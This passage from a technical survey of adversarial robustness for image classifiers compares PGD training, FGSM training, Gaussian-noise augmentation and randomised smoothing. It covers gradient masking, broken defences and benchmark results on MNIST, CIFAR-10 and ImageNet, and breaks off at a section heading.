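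Training on FGSM gave no protection against PGD. The FGSM-trained network was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, which indicates label leaking. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 42.3 points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory", since the network misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

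PGD training worked better on larger networks. The version with ordinary layer widths reached 43.7% under PGD after PGD training, only two points less than the wider version, but its clean accuracy was 79.4% instead of 87.3%. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a very small network and kept doubling its size. The smallest versions could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD they gave the same answer for every image. Their explanation is that a simple boundary may separate the training points but still cut through the small cubes of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that goes around all the cubes has to be more complicated.

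### Why MNIST looked almost solved

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run and 89.3% under the strongest attack listed, which used 100 PGD steps with 20 restarts. The same network with standard training had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues examined the trained network's weights and found that it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αv − β) for a pixel value v, which is zero until v passes a threshold. If a pixel lies more than ε below the threshold, no allowed perturbation changes the filter's output.

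This strategy works because MNIST digits are almost black and white. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. If a developer rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip at most that 6%. A standard network with rounding but no adversarial training had at most 11.4% error under a multi-step white-box attack, about the same as the PGD-trained network. The MNIST result therefore gives little reason to expect similar robustness on photographs, for which nobody knows an equally simple filter.

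### Gradient masking

The failure of one-step training has a specific cause, which Tramèr and colleagues worked out. A network can reach a low loss on FGSM images by becoming robust. It can also do so by making FGSM a bad attack, so that

> L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A network can resist the one-step attack FGSM without being robust. Its loss surface only needs to curve sharply close to each training image. Suppose the loss rises slightly to the left of an image before falling again, while a high peak lies further off to the right. The gradient at the image points left, so FGSM moves left by the full allowed distance and misses the peak. This is a case of gradient masking, and the training objective does not distinguish it from real robustness, because both give a low loss on the images that FGSM produces.

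Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class. This one-step attack raised the loss to an average of 19% of what a multi-step attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average input gradient had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not become flatter around the images.

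They then attacked both networks in other ways. In one attack, they moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, using the signs of Gaussian noise, and then used the other half for a step based on the gradient at the new point. The random step takes the image out of the sharply curved region. The table gives error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256, where both networks misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

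| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An attack computed on a different model was much weaker against the ordinary network than one computed on the network itself. Against the adversarially trained network, the attack from the different model was the stronger one, which should not happen if the trained network's gradients are informative. A random step followed by a gradient step was also a stronger attack on this network than two gradient steps, so near its training images, its gradients were less useful to an attacker than a random direction.

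Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way was over 90% accurate against the randomised one-step attack but only 18.0% accurate against 20 steps of PGD.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Masking arises because the network being trained also determines the attack it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the adversarial images from other networks, which were already trained and held fixed. For each batch, they randomly chose either the current network or one of the fixed ones to generate the attack. The current network cannot weaken an attack computed on another network's gradients, so it lowers the loss by classifying the attacked images correctly.

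This ensemble adversarial training improved robustness to attacks transferred from networks not used in training. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the highest error under 15 or more such attacks fell from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training to 27.0%, while error on clean images rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. This network placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences against black-box attacks.

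Ensemble training did not make networks robust to white-box attackers. Against multi-step attacks and the randomised one-step attack, error rates were similar to those from ordinary one-step training. Ensemble training is therefore a defence against attackers who cannot see the model, and it depends on new attacks not being much stronger than those used in training.

### Defences that mask gradients by design

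*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many defences of the time masked gradients by construction, whereas one-step training does so by accident. The paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the developers had chosen.

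Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its developers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination. Plain PGD training does better than 30%, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. The combined network had trained on weak attacks and did not learn to resist stronger ones.

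Other defences made random choices at prediction time, which gave the attacker a different gradient on each run. One resized and padded each ImageNet image at random, and its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced this to 0%. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%, and adding it to a PGD-trained network did not make the network more robust.

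Two of the nine defences survived, and both were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training, which combines multi-step attacks on an earlier network with one-step attacks on the current one, kept 15% at half that budget. PGD training keeps over 70% at that smaller budget, so cascade training survived because the robustness claimed for it was modest.

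Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network shows neither of the first two. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 45.8% under PGD, and 64.2% on PGD images made using an independently trained copy of the network.

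### Testing the first-order claim

The conjecture that PGD training protects against all gradient-based attacks has held up fairly well for the norm and budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues tested an attack that maximises the difference between wrong and right class scores instead of the cross-entropy. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 46.8% under this attack, slightly above the 45.8% under ordinary PGD.

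Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a harder test, on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues with 87.14% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The three gradient-based attacks in the ensemble, run separately, left between 44.28% and 44.75%. Better gradient attacks therefore exist, but they lowered robust accuracy by only about three points. By comparison, 13 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested lost more than ten points, and eight of those lost more than 30.

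On MNIST, AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 88.50%, compared with a reported 89.62%. The strongest of its four attacks was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On its own, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the strongest gradient-based attack reduced it to 90.57%. Evaluation with gradient-based attacks alone therefore slightly overestimated the network's robustness, even at the maximum perturbation size used in training.

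An average over test images can also hide weak spots. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted some in the training data. They took the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images that seemed easiest to push across a class boundary and gave each the label of its most likely wrong class. After PGD training at 8/255, they looked for perturbations that would make the network predict the original label. They succeeded for 91.10% of the planted images whose false labels the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The contrast overstates the danger to ordinary inputs, because the planted images really do show the attack's target class. But it shows that PGD training protects images very unevenly, and that the network can remain fragile around examples it has memorised.

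### Other norms and larger budgets

The conjecture covers different attack methods within a fixed threat model. Protection weakens outside that threat model, sometimes abruptly. The MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when perturbations were only slightly larger. Mądry and colleagues suspect that its thresholds were tuned to exactly that value. The CIFAR-10 network, which had no such thresholds, lost accuracy more gradually beyond 8/255.

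The MNIST network was much less robust to ℓ2-bounded attacks than PGD indicated. When Mądry and colleagues attacked it with ℓ2-bounded PGD, they found hardly any adversarial examples, even at a budget of 4.5. That budget is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white, and some of the perturbed images they printed had changed so much that their true label would be different, so no classifier should be robust at that distance. They then used a decision-based attack, which uses only the network's final predictions, and found the network far more fragile. Its threshold filters had probably masked the gradient that PGD follows, because a filter that outputs zero has no slope. PGD training can therefore produce gradient masking too. The network was still more robust to ℓ2 attacks than one with standard training.

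Attacks also succeeded with changes that no norm budget describes well. Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees, which by itself caused less than 5% error, and then applied a multi-step attack. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the PGD-trained network and the network that rounds its pixels. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%. A developer could add rotations and flipped pixels to the training attack, but nobody knows how to list every change an attacker might make.

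### Protection that depends on the training attack

The protection can be narrow even when the norm and budget stay the same. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or fabricated, with an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255. For training they used FGSM, four-step PGD, and FPBA, an attack designed to exploit frequency patterns as well as pixels. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attack differed from the one used in training.

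| Detector | Trained on FGSM, attacked with PGD | Trained on PGD, attacked with FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xception | 53.8% | 7.0% |
| UCF | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| SPSL | 67.6% | 42.7% |
| SRM | 7.9% | 40.2% |
| RECCE | 72.0% | 41.4% |

Every detector in the table failed less than 2% of the time against the attack it was trained on. As expected, training Xception on PGD, the stronger attack, also protected it against FGSM, the weaker one. But FGSM still fooled the other four PGD-trained detectors in 24% to 43% of cases, and SRM did better when trained on FGSM than on PGD.

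The training method probably explains much of this. Serrano and colleagues made the adversarial images in advance and used them as 20% of the training set. They did not generate attacks against the current model at each step, so their method is not adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues. The test attacks also came from undefended detectors. A detector could therefore do well by learning to recognise the traces a particular attack leaves in an image, without becoming less sensitive to small changes in general. PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave the opposite result, with higher accuracy under FGSM than under PGD.

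Training on all three attacks reduced the average success rate to 1.1% for attacks made on a detector of the same design. But this protection did not extend to Celeb-DF-V2, a second collection of faces, made with a different face-swapping method. There, attacks of the same kind succeeded 53% of the time against undefended detectors, 59.1% against detectors trained on all three attacks, and 66.1% against detectors trained on FGSM alone.

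## From 2017: Gaussian noise as a defence against deliberate attacks

In 2017, the year PGD training was introduced, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat at IBM proposed a defence that uses only Gaussian noise in training, with no attacks. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, they argued that noise would protect a network better than adversarial training, with almost no extra computation. Earlier results had been less encouraging, with noise giving almost no protection in Goodfellow's and Kurakin's controls and only a small gain in Gu and Rigazio's experiments.

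### The proposal

They use the usual objective for Gaussian-noise augmentation, the average loss over random perturbations, and estimate it by drawing N noisy copies of each image.

In their main experiments, N was 10, and σ was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They also replaced the network's ReLU units with bounded ones, whose output cannot exceed 1, to stop perturbations from growing from layer to layer. The bounded units had mixed effects, and the figures below are for noise alone.

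Adversarial training usually adds one altered copy of each image, so it strengthens the network in one direction per image and may leave it weak in the others. Random noise points in a different direction each time, which was Zantedeschi and colleagues' main argument for using it. They also argued that Gaussian noise, unlike uniform noise, teaches a network to lower its confidence gradually as an input moves away from the training data.

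They illustrated both points with toy datasets of points in a plane, arranged in concentric circles or half-moons. In a plane, ten random draws of noise cover most directions fairly well, and their lengths vary widely. Neither is true of images. On CIFAR-10, all ten draws will be nearly at right angles to whatever direction an attacker chooses. Their lengths also hardly vary. With σ = 0.05, about 95% of noise vectors are between 2.70 and 2.84 long, so a network is trained on the clean image and a thin shell around it, with almost nothing in between.

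Drawing random noise takes much less computation than computing an attack, but the network still has to train on every noisy copy. Ten copies per image add about ten gradient computations, while seven-step PGD training needs eight in total. Noise augmentation takes little computation when the developer draws one new copy each time an image comes up, as most later researchers have done.

### Tests against weak attacks

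Zantedeschi and colleagues directly attacked the defended networks only with versions of FGSM, with or without a random first step. In one test they gradually increased the perturbation until the network's prediction changed. The average perturbation needed, relative to the length of the image vector, was 0.202 for an undefended network, 0.226 for one trained on FGSM and 0.440 for one trained on noise. On MNIST, noise also reduced the average size of the loss gradient from 0.061 to 0.024, as Bishop's slope penalty would suggest. Training on FGSM instead raised it to 0.075, which fits the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues found after one-step training.

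Zantedeschi and colleagues also used three stronger attacks. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) repeatedly changes the pixel with the largest derivative. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses an optimiser to find a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm. But the team computed these attacks on a separate, undefended network and tested the defended networks on the resulting images. The table gives accuracy on such transferred images, with ε = 0.1 for FGSM.

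| Dataset and attack | No defence | Trained on FGSM | Trained on noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, FGSM | 94.5% | 91.9% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, random step then FGSM | 40.7% | 49.8% | 80.3% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 93.1% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 51.6% | 51.9% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random step then FGSM | 57.2% | 63.3% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 77.8% | 71.0% | 76.6% |

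Training with noise did better than FGSM training in every row. On CIFAR-10, however, the noise-trained network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one under all three stronger attacks. These attacks are designed to find the smallest change that fools the network they are computed on, and a change that small probably has little effect on a different network. If so, the last row mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images.

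None of these tests would count as strong today. Success against FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, since a network can withstand it and still fail completely under PGD. Transferred images test only a black-box threat model. The paper does not test the noise-trained networks with PGD or compare them with PGD-trained ones, so it shows only that noise can beat one-step adversarial training under weak attacks.

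The method nevertheless became easy to use. In 2018 the same three researchers and several colleagues released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences that includes Gaussian augmentation.

### The half-space formula

Ford and colleagues studied noise to find out whether adversarial examples are surprising, given how often networks fail on noisy images. They trained networks on noise to test their explanation, and did not recommend this training as a defence.

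Their argument begins with a linear classifier, whose errors all lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Let x₀ be an image that the classifier gets right, d the distance from x₀ to the boundary, and u the vector of length 1 that points from x₀ straight towards the boundary. The classifier gets a noisy copy x₀ + δ wrong when the noise moves it at least d in the direction u, that is, when u·δ ≥ d.

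The quantity u·δ is the sum of the terms uᵢδᵢ. These are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances σ²uᵢ², and the uᵢ² add up to 1. The sum is therefore normal with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the error rate μ in noise is

> μ = P(u·δ ≥ d) = 1 − Φ(d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

Solving for d gives

> d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

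The result is positive for error rates below one half, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is then negative.

Suppose a linear classifier has an error rate of 1% on noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image. If the image had only three inputs, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times further than the nearest error, even though the classifier gets 99% of noisy copies right.

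The distance can be even smaller in the ℓ∞ norm. If all entries of u have the same magnitude, an attacker can cover the distance of 0.23 by changing every pixel value by 0.0042, about one of 255 brightness steps.

### How well the formula fits real networks

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how far they depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error in ℓ2 distance. For a linear model, that distance would be 2.33 times the noise level. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images came close to this ratio, whether the network had ordinary training, Gaussian-noise augmentation or, on CIFAR-10, PGD training. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as one would expect from the errors in noise, and explaining them does not require the scattered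 "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed.

On average, both kinds of training increased the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Noise augmentation had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and PGD training had the larger effect on distance. The PGD-trained network departed furthest from the formula, with errors further from the clean image than the formula would predict from its errors in noise. Improving one kind of robustness therefore helps the other, but training on noise is not a full substitute for training on attacks.

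The fit is only approximate for a single image. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a poodle is at a distance of 0.246, but a PGD attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an image at a distance of only 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur.

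### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for every classifier, linear or not. It concerns the surroundings of noisy images instead of clean ones. Let E be the error set, x a random noisy copy of some image, and μ the probability that x falls in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for any distance ε,

> P(distance from x to E ≤ ε) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

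The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. A half-space therefore has the fewest noisy images near it of all error sets with the same probability, much as a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with the same area.

If μ is below one half, setting ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right side Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of all noisy copies therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, the same distance as in the half-space formula. If the classifier gets 99% of noisy copies right at σ = 0.1, at least half of them still lie within 0.23 of an error. The only way to guarantee a larger distance from typical noisy images to the nearest error is to make fewer errors in noise.

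Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this limit. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD on each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. All five networks were close to the best possible value for their error rates. Ford and colleagues concluded that PGD training makes a CIFAR-10 network more robust around noisy images mainly by reducing its errors on those images.

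The theorem applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the clean image. For example, a classifier's errors could be exactly the points more than 5.71 away from a clean CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies. Nearly all noisy copies would lie close to an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would have no adversarial example within 5.71. For clean images, the link between noise and attacks depends on the observation that real error sets resemble half-spaces.

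The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations by ignoring pixel changes below a threshold, which did not help it in noise. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues conclude that models will not be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust on average. That is too strong as a general rule, because this network is fairly robust to attacks up to the size it was trained on but less accurate than an ordinary network in noise.

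### Errors that remain after training on noise

Training on noise removes a network's errors on noisy versions of the training images but leaves many on new images. This limits its use as a defence against adversarial examples, even if errors in noise predict them. Ford and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels and tested each version at the level used in training. The last column uses the half-space formula to calculate the error rate in noise that an image would need to stay below for its nearest error to be farther away than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

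| Noise level σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images | Error rate needed for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | about 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 2.3% |

At low noise levels the network makes few errors, but the required error rate is too small to achieve. More noise allows a higher error rate, but the network also makes more errors. At σ = 0.15, the network was right on 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For an image with the average test error rate of 22.5%, the nearest error would be about 0.11 away.

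Some test images do better than these averages, but the errors are not confined to a few difficult images. With a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. The formula implies that each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

The same gap appeared on ImageNet. An Inception v3 network trained with noise at σ = 0.4 correctly classified 78.3% of noisy training images and 65.2% of noisy test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was 74.2%, slightly below the 75.9% of a network trained without noise.

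Ford and colleagues then ran 100-step PGD attacks on ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. Training on noise gave moderately more protection than ordinary training, and adversarial training gave more still. This was a better test than the one-step attacks of 2017, and the result supports the view that training on noise moves the nearest errors somewhat further away.

### Noise as a test for gradient masking

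The link between noise and attacks provides a simple way to check other defences. A defence that moves errors further from the original input should usually also reduce errors in noise, which anyone can measure without designing an attack. Ford and colleagues tried this on several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues or others had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, denoising and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If the developers had run this test, they would have had reason to doubt their results before anyone broke the defences.

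The check can mislead. The PGD-trained MNIST network fails it despite being robust within its ℓ∞ bound, and a network trained on Gaussian noise passes it easily whether or not it can withstand an attack.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues also tested both methods on the types of natural damage collected by Hendrycks and Dietterich. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of this test set, averaged over the five severities in every row except the last two.

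| Type of damage | Ordinary training | PGD training | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types except Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

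Shot noise is the grainy noise of photographs taken in poor light, and impulse noise changes scattered pixels to extreme values. Training on Gaussian noise helped with both, so its benefit extended beyond the type of noise used in training. PGD training also raised accuracy on them considerably, though it used no random noise beyond its starting points. PGD training did better than noise augmentation on blurred images. On Gaussian blur, for example, its accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 74.2% after training with σ up to 0.1 and 75.3% after ordinary training.

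Both methods made networks much less accurate on fog and low contrast, and noise augmentation did more harm than PGD training. With σ up to 0.4, these losses pulled average accuracy below that of the ordinary network. Because a benchmark average can hide a serious weakness, a noise-trained network with a good overall score could still be a poor choice for a camera that has to work in fog.

On ImageNet, training with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.4 raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% over the types of image damage that the team could test. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, while accuracy on fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0%. These figures are for images damaged in memory and passed straight to the network. The images in the published test set were saved as JPEG files after the damage, and the compression altered them slightly. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained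 network was 57% accurate on the images in memory and 10% on the JPEG files. Robustness to Gaussian noise can thus disappear after a routine step that people can hardly see the effect of and that nobody chose to fool the network.

### The two methods under AutoAttack

The most direct comparison of the two methods comes from PRBench. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks for it, on seven datasets with 13 training methods. On CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18, a medium-sized residual network. PGD training took ten attack steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and noise training used one random perturbation per image, drawn uniformly from the same budget.

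| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, 20 steps | Under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.05% | 0.0% | 3 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 49.5% | 46.3% | 30 |

Noise augmentation added no measurable training time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, but it gave no protection against AutoAttack. PGD training took ten times as long and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, but the resulting model classified 46.3% of test images correctly under attack.

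Zhang and colleagues also report attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained with Gaussian noise for two other datasets, CINIC-10 and ImageNet-50, and the result was the same on both. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. ImageNet-50 has full-sized photographs from 50 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Gaussian noise: clean accuracy | Gaussian noise: under AutoAttack | PGD: clean accuracy | PGD: under AutoAttack |
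| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CINIC-10 | 84.0% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet-50 | 79.1% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 31.8% |

Larger networks did not change this. The largest one tested, a vision transformer, processes an image as a sequence of patches and had been pretrained on other data. After training on uniform noise, it had 98.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% under AutoAttack. After PGD training, it had 87.9% clean accuracy and 43.1% under AutoAttack, but each epoch took 950 seconds instead of 82.

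Drawing more noise per image did not help either. A method from Robey and colleagues draws 20 random perturbations of each image and concentrates on those with the highest losses. In PRBench, the resulting network kept 33.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 0.0% under both AutoAttack and a Carlini–Wagner attack, which suggests that gradient masking inflated the PGD result. The method took 61 seconds per epoch, about twice as long as PGD training.

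### Why a moderate improvement can still mean zero

These zeros are consistent with the moderate improvement Ford and colleagues saw. Training on noise could double the distance from each image to its nearest error and still leave all of those errors within the attacker's budget.

Ford and colleagues also used larger noise, with σ up to 0.4, while Zhang and colleagues kept theirs within 8/255, or about 0.03. PRBench therefore shows that noise no larger than the attacker's budget gives no protection, but it does not test much larger noise.

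The half-space formula explains why small noise fails. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image up to 1.74 towards a flat boundary, which is 55 standard deviations of noise with σ = 8/255. The network therefore gets no training examples from the region the attack reaches.

With only two inputs, the same attacker could move 1.4 standard deviations, and about 8% of random draws would go at least that far in the same direction. Random noise then covers the dangerous region quite well. This is probably why noise worked so smoothly on the toy datasets of Zantedeschi and colleagues, and why the plots of those datasets were a poor guide to how noise would work on images.

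Larger noise reduces the gap but does not close it. At σ = 0.25, a distance of 1.74 is seven standard deviations, so the error rate in noise would have to be below about two in a trillion. Ford and colleagues' network trained at that noise level averaged 37.8% error on noisy test images. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is much easier to resist, because the error rate in the same noise only has to be below 2.3%. Noise training is therefore likely to do better against small ℓ2 attacks than against the usual ℓ∞ attack, though PRBench did not measure this.

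### Accuracy under random perturbations

PRBench was built mainly to measure probabilistic robustness. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations of each test image within a given ℓ∞ radius and recorded how often the network stayed correct. With Gaussian perturbations at a radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the score was 99.5% for the PGD-trained network and 99.2% for one trained on Gaussian noise. At a radius of 0.12, the scores were 91.5% and 70.5%. From results like these, they conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random perturbations.

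But these scores include only images that the network classified correctly when they were clean. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because a wrong answer that survives noise has no value. The rule is reasonable, but it also leaves a network's mistakes on clean images out of its score. The PGD-trained network misclassified 16.2% of clean images, and the Gaussian-noise network only 6.7%.

Multiplying each score by clean accuracy counts those images as failures. The product is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. The table shows this product for CIFAR-10.

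| Radius | Gaussian test noise: trained on noise | Gaussian test noise: PGD-trained | Uniform test noise: trained on noise | Uniform test noise: PGD-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 92.6% | 83.4% | 92.8% | 83.5% |
| 0.08 | 86.1% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| 0.10 | 77.8% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.12 | 65.8% | 76.7% | 79.6% | 79.5% |

The noise-trained network now leads by about nine points at the radius used in training, but its accuracy falls faster as the radius grows. Under Gaussian noise, the PGD-trained network overtakes it at about 0.1. Under uniform noise, which lowered accuracy less at the same radius, the two are level at 0.12. Adversarial training is "free" in this sense only if the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable.

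The radius at which PGD training becomes more accurate also depends on the data. On CINIC-10 with uniform test noise, the Gaussian-noise network has 83.3% accuracy at a radius of 0.03, compared with 67.9% for the PGD-trained network, but at 0.12 it has only 44.0%, compared with 60.8%. On the larger photographs of ImageNet-50, the Gaussian-noise network is more accurate at every radius tested, with 78.5% compared with 63.3% at 0.03 and 72.0% compared with 58.8% at 0.12. Noise augmentation is therefore often more accurate than PGD training against random perturbations of moderate size, and it takes less computation, but the same Gaussian-noise networks have zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

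## From 2018: noise at prediction time and guaranteed robustness

A network trained on Gaussian noise can be used to build a classifier with guaranteed robustness, even if the network alone fails under every strong attack. The method, randomised smoothing, adds noise at prediction time as well as in training. The system makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the result.

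The trained network f is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g built from it is

> g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + δ) = c ) is largest, with δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The guarantee covers g, not f. An attacker may still find a tiny perturbation that changes f's prediction on the original image, but to change g's prediction, a single perturbation has to change f's prediction on a large share of the noisy copies. The noise is also far larger than the attack. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, while a typical attack budget is 0.5.

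### From differential privacy to an exact bound

Earlier defences had used random noise at prediction time without any proof of robustness. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first proof in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. A randomised computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records.

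PixelDP adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer and averages the class scores over many draws. Differential privacy then limits how far an attacker can move each average. An attack can raise an average score s to at most e^β s + γ and lower it to no less than (s − γ)/e^β, where the constants β and γ depend on the amount of noise and the size of the attack. If the top class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit, the attack cannot change the prediction. Earlier certification methods depended on the internal details of small networks, but PixelDP treats most of the network as a black box. It was the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet.

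These limits were too cautious. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common class, A, on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

> R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

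Suppose σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. The formula derived from differential privacy gives only 0.14 for the same case.

### Why the guarantee holds

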